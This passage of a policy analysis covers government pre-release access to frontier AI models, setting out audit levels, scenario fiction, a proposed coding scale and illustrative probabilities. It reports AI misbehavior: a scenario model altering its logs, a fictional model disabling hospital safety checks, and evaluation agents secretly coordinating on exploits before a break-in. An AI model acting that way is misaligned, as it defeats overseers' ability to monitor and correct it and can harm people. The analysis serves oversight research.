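| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Black-box queries of several versions, with reasoning and logits; filters on or off; some internal information | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; records of computing use; safety documents; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
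| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They wanted all frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1, and the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China, and would probably need governments to take part.

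Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would use up the annual budget of the US government's testing center.

Brundage's auditors examine the whole company, which is the main difference from Charnock's scheme. A developer may run many models at once, including internal ones with more freedom than the public product, so an accurate audit of the public model can still give a misleading picture of the company. Government testers who see only the next product due for launch could be misled in the same way.

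The same color term also means different things in different schemes. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box and de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also classify logits as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues include them at AAL-1, alongside black-box queries. A coder who reads that a government had "grey-box access" should find out what its testers could do and record that.

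### Leaks, trade secrets and technical replies

Developers' main worry about deeper access is that secrets will leak. A tester can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious tester could use a version without safety training to help with a cyberattack, and that people who test for several companies might carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising testers also takes up staff time that a company may need elsewhere.

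One technical reply is de facto white-box access, in which the weights never leave the developer's servers. Testers could develop their analyses on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. But Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations may let a tester reconstruct the model, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests. Another option is to bring testers to a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

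A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, could let testers examine a model without the developer revealing its weights or the testers revealing their questions. This would be useful to officials whose questions are classified. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried the approach with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

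There are also legal safeguards, such as nondisclosure agreements and liability for leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rivals regularly recruit them. This is reassuring about private auditors, whom a company can sue, but less so about government testers, and the American executive order of June 2026 gives companies no enforceable rights if officials leak a model.

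### Government access in *AI 2027* and its successors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research. Government officials' access to the models changes several times, mostly because OpenBrain or the White House decides to change it.

In the scenario AI 2027, a few dozen US officials know in January 2027 what the unreleased Agent-2 can do. In February, OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. No law requires this, but the company wants to stay on good terms with the government, the only actor that can stop it, and expects the government to find out anyway. The main narrative describes the presentation and officials' interest in the model's hacking skills, but not what the institute's testers could do with the model.

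By May, the president and advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. British testers know nothing about it, although OpenBrain had agreed to share models with them before deployment. The agreement defined deployment as external, and OpenBrain is using Agent-3 only internally. The real American executive order has a similar gap, since internal use does not open its 30-day window.

In July, outside evaluators get a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, one week before its public release. One of them fine-tunes it on biological weapons data and finds it frighteningly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway. The evaluators have deep access, since they can fine-tune the model, but little time and no power to delay the launch.

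In AI 2027, the White House gives its closest intelligence allies limited API access to Agent-3 in August. The allies are furious in October, when a leak reveals that OpenBrain has a much stronger model, Agent-4. After the leak, the US government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. American officials, who had been receiving briefings, now help run the company under a contract rather than a testing law. In one of the two endings, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers.

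*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the first story, gives officials a legal right to access. Another fictional company's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Congress then requires AI companies to give the Energy Department the weights of their frontier models. The passage about this law mentions no deadline and does not specify whether the department must get the weights before a company uses a model internally.

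In the story, the president orders two companies in October 2027 to hand over their leading models' complete memories and output logs. The models then test each other under the department's supervision. No real government is publicly known to have had access this deep. The results are still ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has altered its logs, and officials have no way to know whether the data is genuine. Tamper-evident logs, which Brundage and colleagues include only at AAL-4, are meant to expose this kind of interference.

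AI Futures Project has since moved from forecasts towards proposals. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, according to its list of posts. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. *AI 2027* had said that its story was not a recommendation, so a coder should not treat the two works as the same kind of evidence about what states are likely to do.

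### Government access in scenarios for planners

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* on June 15, 2026, to help British policymakers test their assumptions and plans. It built the five scenarios (Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) from six critical uncertainties. The report came out three days after the American export-control letter that probably cut off British testers from Fable 5. Anyone using the scenarios to plan for an emergency should specify in each one which models the AI Security Institute can examine and whether Washington can stop it from doing so.

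RAND, an American research organization, treats officials' ignorance as part of the problem to solve. Its "Day After AGI" exercises, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), simulate a meeting of the president's senior national security officials. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year. An American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for help.

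RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants had to judge whether such technical claims were true. After six runs of the exercise, Girven listed credible technical verification and ways of working with AI companies among the recurring needs. The company in this scenario wants officials' support, so it has a reason to let them look, but it also has a reason to show them only its best results. Participants also discussed access in the other direction, including whether the government should give AI companies classified data.

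RAND could use the same exercise to measure how much early access is worth. Half the groups could receive a report from government testers who had used the company's model for 30 days, and the other half only the company's claim. If both halves made the same recommendations, access would matter less in this situation than its supporters assume.

A separate RAND study describes eight outcomes of AGI development and focuses on how centralized development and ownership are. Centralization affects government access but does not determine it. A government that runs the only advanced project can examine its own model at any time, whereas a single dominant company might show officials very little.

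In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) developed five scenarios, partly using morphological analysis, which combines possible values of the main uncertain factors. Government access before release could be one of those factors.

### Where the scales and the stories fall short

The table compares how the audit schemes and the two most detailed stories treat the three dimensions of access.

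| Work | Depth | Timing | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Five kinds of access | Not graded | Not graded |
| Charnock and colleagues | Three levels | Length of testing before release | Not graded |
| Brundage and colleagues | Four levels | Length of audit, up to continuous | A matter for each agreement; not graded |
| *AI 2027* | From briefings to joint management | Varies by model and by country | Rights change by contract; no notice period or cost of withdrawal |
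| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Weights, then memories and logs | Begins after a fatal accident | A law, then a presidential order |

A coder can adopt much of the audit schemes' detail on depth of access, but their treatment of time is less useful. Charnock's period of 20 business days before "release" could end at either the partner release or the public one. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 avoids this problem, but no government has publicly arranged anything like it.

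Revocability gets the least attention. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to define when someone may restrict or revoke access, but a company that can cancel access on a day's notice could receive the same assurance level as one bound to provide it for a year. That omission is reasonable in a scale for judging a finished audit, but a scenario writer has to know whether officials will still have access next month.

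Access changes in both stories, but for American officials it only grows, at least until the autumn of 2027. No company stops its briefings, and no court or rival agency takes the weights away. Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 in 2026 shows that access can also disappear within weeks. If OpenBrain had stopped briefing the government after February in *AI 2027*, officials would have spent the spring preparing for Agent-2, which is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, while the company was already running Agent-3.

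## Coding depth, timing and revocability across the cases

British testers lost early access to Anthropic's models in September 2026 and apparently regained it by November. Scenario writers need a scale with written rules to record such changes. The scheme described here is a proposal that no government or research group has adopted, and nobody has tested whether two coders working separately would assign the same values.

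### The proposed scale

Depth has five levels:

- 0: documents about the model, such as the developer's own test results
- 1: the release version, with the safeguards that the public will meet
- 2: a copy with fewer safeguards than the release version
- 3: the model's internals, such as its weights and activations
- 4: models that the company uses only internally, which government evaluators examine from inside the company

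Each level includes the ones before it. The numbers show only the order of the levels. Going from 1 to 2 may not add the same amount of access as going from 3 to 4, so an average depth of 2.5 would be meaningless.

Level 4 fits the scale least well because it depends on which models officials can access as well as how closely they can examine them. An official stationed at a company might be able to query an internal model but never see its weights. A coder should record that as "1, including internal models" and reserve 4 for evaluators who also have all the access in the lower levels.

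Coders record timing as a number of days before a named event. In the earlier example, a company's staff start using a model on January 15, 2027, officials receive it on March 2, trusted partners on April 1 and the public on May 1. Officials then have the model 60 days before public release, 30 days before partner release and 46 days after internal use began, which a coder can write as −46. Coders name the event because the government's press office would presumably quote the 60 and its critics the −46.

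Revocability has three entries: who can end the access, how much notice they must give, and what they would lose by ending it. The first entry should include outsiders, since the White House interrupted British access without being a party to it. In the American case, it should also include Congress, which could end the reviews by not funding them, because Section 5 of the White House's June 2026 order makes everything in the order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

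If access returns, the coder should record when the interruption began and ended, and explain the choice of start date. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that British access returned after 17 days, the time from Politico's report of the American request to the reported reversal. But Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing 40 days before the reversal. The 40 days are the better measure because the interruption began before the request became public.

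### Rules for assigning values

Each coded value should cover one government and one developer on one date. In September 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so a single value for "the UK" would be wrong about one of the two companies. Agreements also differ between developers. For example, the new research memorandum UK AISI announced with Google DeepMind is not evidence of what Anthropic provides.

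Coders should record actual practice rather than promises. The safety pact of September 2026 should not raise any government's depth, because *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a promise of independent audits and "robust internal controls". *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on July 21 it had already given the US government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. That counts as practice, though the only evidence is the company's word.

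Promises and legal powers are still worth noting beside the value, because they can become practice later. The rule undercounts arrangements that both sides keep secret.

Coding access as "none" requires evidence that officials did not get the model, such as the UK institute director's acknowledgment about Mythos 5.1. Without such evidence, as with Claude Opus 5.5, the value stays "unknown". If coders entered "none" whenever they found no published test, American access would appear to collapse in June 2026, when officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to pause its public reports, even though the center reportedly kept testing.

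Where terms are secret, coders should give a range, with a source for each end. For OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI disclosed only "a limited period of access" before release. They gave OpenAI initial findings before the launch on December 5, 2024, so they had the model at least one day earlier. OpenAI's memorandum with the US institute became public on August 29. If the company sent nothing before then, American testers had o1 for at most 98 days before release. The resulting range of 1 to 98 days is not very informative, but replacing it with the midpoint would introduce a figure of about 50 days that nobody has reported.

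The American framework of August 2026 is harder to code because even the companies that saw it may disagree about its contents. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let companies scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were largely relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as little more than the government telling companies that they would know one when they made it. Two careful coders who interviewed different participants could easily assign different values.

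Scenarios should code a government's testing skill and its power to stop a release separately from its depth of access. Otherwise, a coder who knows that a government has excellent testers may code its access as deeper without noticing.

### The cases compared

Five of the six rows in the table concern OpenAI, because it has dealt with all three governments. The row on Anthropic covers the model that Britain did not get access to.

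| Government, developer and date | Depth | Timing | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and OpenAI, December 2024 | 2: the copy of o1 lacked some planned safeguards | 1 to 98 days before public release: testers reported findings before launch, and the memorandum dates from August | Either side, notice unknown, low cost: the memorandum was reportedly not binding |
| US and OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 to 3: developers "frequently" supply copies with reduced safeguards, and secure storage might include the weights | Practice unknown; terms 0 to 30 days before partner release: the order sets only a maximum | Either side, notice unknown; higher cost for OpenAI: the export-control order showed what officials could do |
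| UK and OpenAI, December 2024 | 2: the institutes described a single version of o1 | At least 1 day before public release: testers reported findings before launch | Either side, no known notice, low cost: no law required access |
| UK and OpenAI, September 2026 | 1 to 2: testers had GPT-6 Astra, but the results with safeguards off came in December | At least 1 day before public release: testing preceded the launch | OpenAI, the UK or the White House; no known notice; low cost to Washington: a request was enough |
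| UK and Anthropic, September 2026 | None for Mythos 5.1: the institute's director acknowledged this | None: Anthropic launched the model without British testing | Anthropic had already withheld access, probably under US pressure; no penalty: no British law required access |
| EU and OpenAI, early December 2026 | 0 in practice; legal power up to 3: the Commission has only requested information, but its rules list weights | None known before release; lawyers disagree about whether the power begins before a model reaches the market | OpenAI cannot end the duty by notice: it would have to leave the market, win in court or get the law changed |

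The values coded for the United States are less precise in 2026 than in 2024, even though the government had agreements with more companies by then. In 2024 the institutes published reports that described the copy of the model they had tested. In 2026 NIST described what developers supplied only in general terms. A chart of these values would therefore show greater uncertainty in 2026 rather than deeper access.

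OpenAI told the government what GPT-5.6 could do before giving the model to selected partners on June 26, and Forlini dates the public debut to July 9. Officials therefore knew of its abilities at least 13 days before the public could use it. But the public record does not show when testers received a copy, so any figure for how long they had to test it before release would be a guess.

Coding o1 as 2 is a judgment call. The copy testers received may have lacked safeguards because it was unfinished, not because OpenAI had removed them to help testers. The code depends on what testers could do, whatever the reason. Another coder might reasonably choose 1, so two people should test the rules before they are used widely.

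Among the rows with any access, the EU has the lowest depth but one of the strongest legal powers. A writer should record both values, because the Commission could move from 0 to 3 with a single decision. If a writer recorded only the legal power, European officials in the story would know things that no real European official is publicly known to have learned.

Skill and stopping power have separate entries in the coding. Of Britain, the EU and the US, Britain probably has the most skilled dedicated testing body and the least power to act on what it finds. UK AISI has a much larger budget than the US testing center, though the center can call on specialists from the NSA and other agencies. Britain has no power of its own to delay a release, whereas the Commission can order a model off the EU market and the US government has used export law to stop two models within hours.

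### Models that companies use but do not release

No row in the table reaches level 4, yet the models that only level 4 covers may now be the most dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

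The sources are unnamed, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Mills' account is good evidence that such models exist but weak evidence of how far ahead they are. A coder should record "stronger internal models: yes, size of gap unknown", with the date November 24, 2026.

The June order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so it does not cover models the developer has no plan to release. Mills reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this out of caution would also prevent the government from examining its most dangerous model under the order. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a good argument for letting officials examine such models too.

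The developer could still ask officials whether such a model is covered, but asking is optional, and it would not have to hand anything over if they said yes.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can happen before any release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes what the company's researchers told a security conference. They traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work.

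About two months passed between the first notes and the break-in. Evaluators with level 4 access might have found the message board in that time if they had known where to look. Testers waiting for the kind of launch-ready copy that the August framework favors would not have had the chance to find it.

The incident also complicates the definition of internal use. If internal use begins when staff start using a model for ordinary work, tests like those in May could come before it. A better starting point would be the first time a company runs a model with tools that can act on other computers, including in tests. Companies run many experimental versions, so a practical rule would probably count only models that outperform the developer's best released model on an agreed set of tasks.

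A government could then have a second window that ended when internal use began. In the earlier example, a 30-day window ending on January 15 would open on December 16, 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a draft American bill, would require testing at about this stage. Such a window could delay a company's research as well as its sales, and officials would be testing an unfinished model. Government evaluators who worked inside the company throughout training could avoid some of the delay.

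The August framework may already restrict internal use. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports an ambiguous limit on "employees", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. Even on this reading, staff in the example would have used the model freely for 46 days before the restriction began. This term should be coded as "unknown".

Incident reports are a weaker substitute. Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models caused before release. On October 9, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. If companies comply, officials will learn about some accidents with unreleased models. But these reports count as depth 0 because they are documents, and they arrive after the accident.

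### From access to a change before release

Early access is useful only if it leads to something. Suppose a government has a 0.9 chance of getting access to a dangerous model before release. If it gets access, the chance that its testers finish a useful test in time is 0.6. If they finish, the chance that the developer responds by changing the model or its safeguards before release is 0.5. All three numbers are invented. The chance of a change before release is:

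0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

In 100 such cases, 10 would end without access, 36 with an unfinished test, 27 with a finished test but no response, and 27 with a change. Someone who knew only that this government nearly always gets access would probably expect a much better result.

The multiplication works because each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding. A coder might instead use 0.27 as the chance of a response because developers made changes in 27 of all 100 cases. Multiplying that by 0.9 and 0.6 gives about 0.15, which is too low because it counts the earlier failures twice.

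The example also shows which improvement would help most. Guaranteed access would raise the result only from 0.27 to 0.30. If the government prepared its tests in advance and raised the chance of finishing from 0.6 to 0.9, the result would be about 0.41. Hiring testers would therefore achieve more for this government than a law compelling access. The law would matter most for a government that developers routinely refuse, whose chance of getting access might be 0.1.

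Officials can carry out some responses without the developer. To warn hospitals about a new kind of attack, for example, they need only access and a finished test, and the chance of having both is 0.54. A writer should therefore decide what officials in the story are trying to do before choosing which chances to multiply.

### How long access lasts

Suppose access has a 20% chance of ending each year, which is again an invented number. It then has an 80% chance of lasting one year and about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of lasting three. A writer whose story begins three years from now could reasonably decide by coin toss whether the government still has access.

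This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, whatever the models can do, but the events of 2026 suggest otherwise. American officials used export controls against the models they considered most dangerous, and British testers lost access to Mythos 5.1 but could still use Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards.

Suppose instead that the risk is 5% in a quiet year and 43% in a year when a company builds a model that can break into power stations. Two quiet years followed by one dangerous year give 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.57, which is also 0.51. The three-year figure is the same, but the path is very different:

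| | Constant 20% risk | Risk concentrated in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that access survives year 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance that it survives through year 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Chance that it survives through year 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In the second column, access looks very secure until the year when officials most need it. A coder who estimated the risk from the two quiet years would predict a 0.86 chance that access lasts all three years. That error is easy to make because most of the record before 2026 comes from years when governments had less to fear from the models.

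Capability alone does not determine the coding, however. Axios described OpenAI's Astra as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, but UK AISI still tested it before public release.

The effect may also run in opposite directions for different governments. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government more early access. A dangerous model gives the developer's home government reason to demand access for itself and block it for foreigners. Writers should therefore use separate risks for American and British access, and the British risk should probably rise faster with capability.

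The calculation also treats every ending as permanent. If access has a 20% chance of being interrupted once in a given year, and each interruption lasts 40 days, the government lacks access for an average of 8 days a year, or only about 2% of the time. Counting the models that testers missed is more useful than counting days, because several models can come out in 40 days, as happened in 2026.

### Why a single score would hide too much

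If each country gets a single score, a good value in one dimension can cancel out a disastrous one in another. Anyone comparing 30 countries will still want a single score for each, because it is easy to map and to use in statistics.

Suppose a coder rescales each dimension to run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the deepest, earliest or most secure access. Country A gets 1 for depth, 0 for timing and 1 for security, while country B gets 0.67 for all three, so both average 0.67. But officials in country A first see a model on the day of its release, too late for the developer to change it before anyone uses it. American testers were in much the same position with the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

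Multiplying the three values gives country A 0 and country B about 0.30. This reveals the failure, but it treats depth 2 as half of depth 4, which the scale doesn't support. The 0 also makes country A's access look worthless, although its testers could still warn the public. Using each country's lowest value avoids the arithmetic but hides whether the problem is depth, timing or security, which have different remedies. The 0.27 in the earlier example is different because it is the product of the chances of events that happen one after another.

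Writers who need fewer combinations can choose a few profiles in which access would change the plot. British access in the summer of 2026 was often deep and early but easy to withdraw. Access to an open-weight model is deep and permanent but late. Writers can build a different story from each of these profiles, which they could not do from a score of 0.67.

### Whether access is a capacity at all

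A more basic objection is that access is only an input, so a government could have excellent access and still be confidently wrong. This is why the Federation of American Scientists wants outside experts to check the NSA's assessments. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support, which suggests that OpenAI also sees a shortage of testing capacity.

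Skill can also be useful without early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the UK institute has much to offer besides testing unreleased models. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, its open-source testing software, and so do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Inspect would still work if every American developer stopped giving the UK institute early access to models.

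A skilled government without early access to a closed model could instead study similar hacking abilities a few months later in open-weight models, which it can run on its own computers. UK AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For cyber capabilities, this lag puts a rough upper limit on what a government loses when a developer shuts it out. Four to seven months is still a long time to leave a water company unprepared, and the comparison does not include closed models that companies have never released.

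Access belongs among the capacity variables, although the objection is right that a high access value does not show that a government can do much. British testers could not have learned through skill alone what Mythos 5.1 would do without Fable 5.1's safeguards. What a state can learn depends on both access and skill, so a scenario should give both.

Testers learn by working on the newest models, and many of them could earn more at the companies that build them. If a government lost access for two or three years, some of its best staff would probably leave. A scenario in which Britain loses access in 2027 and regains it in 2030 should not assume that the same team will still be there.
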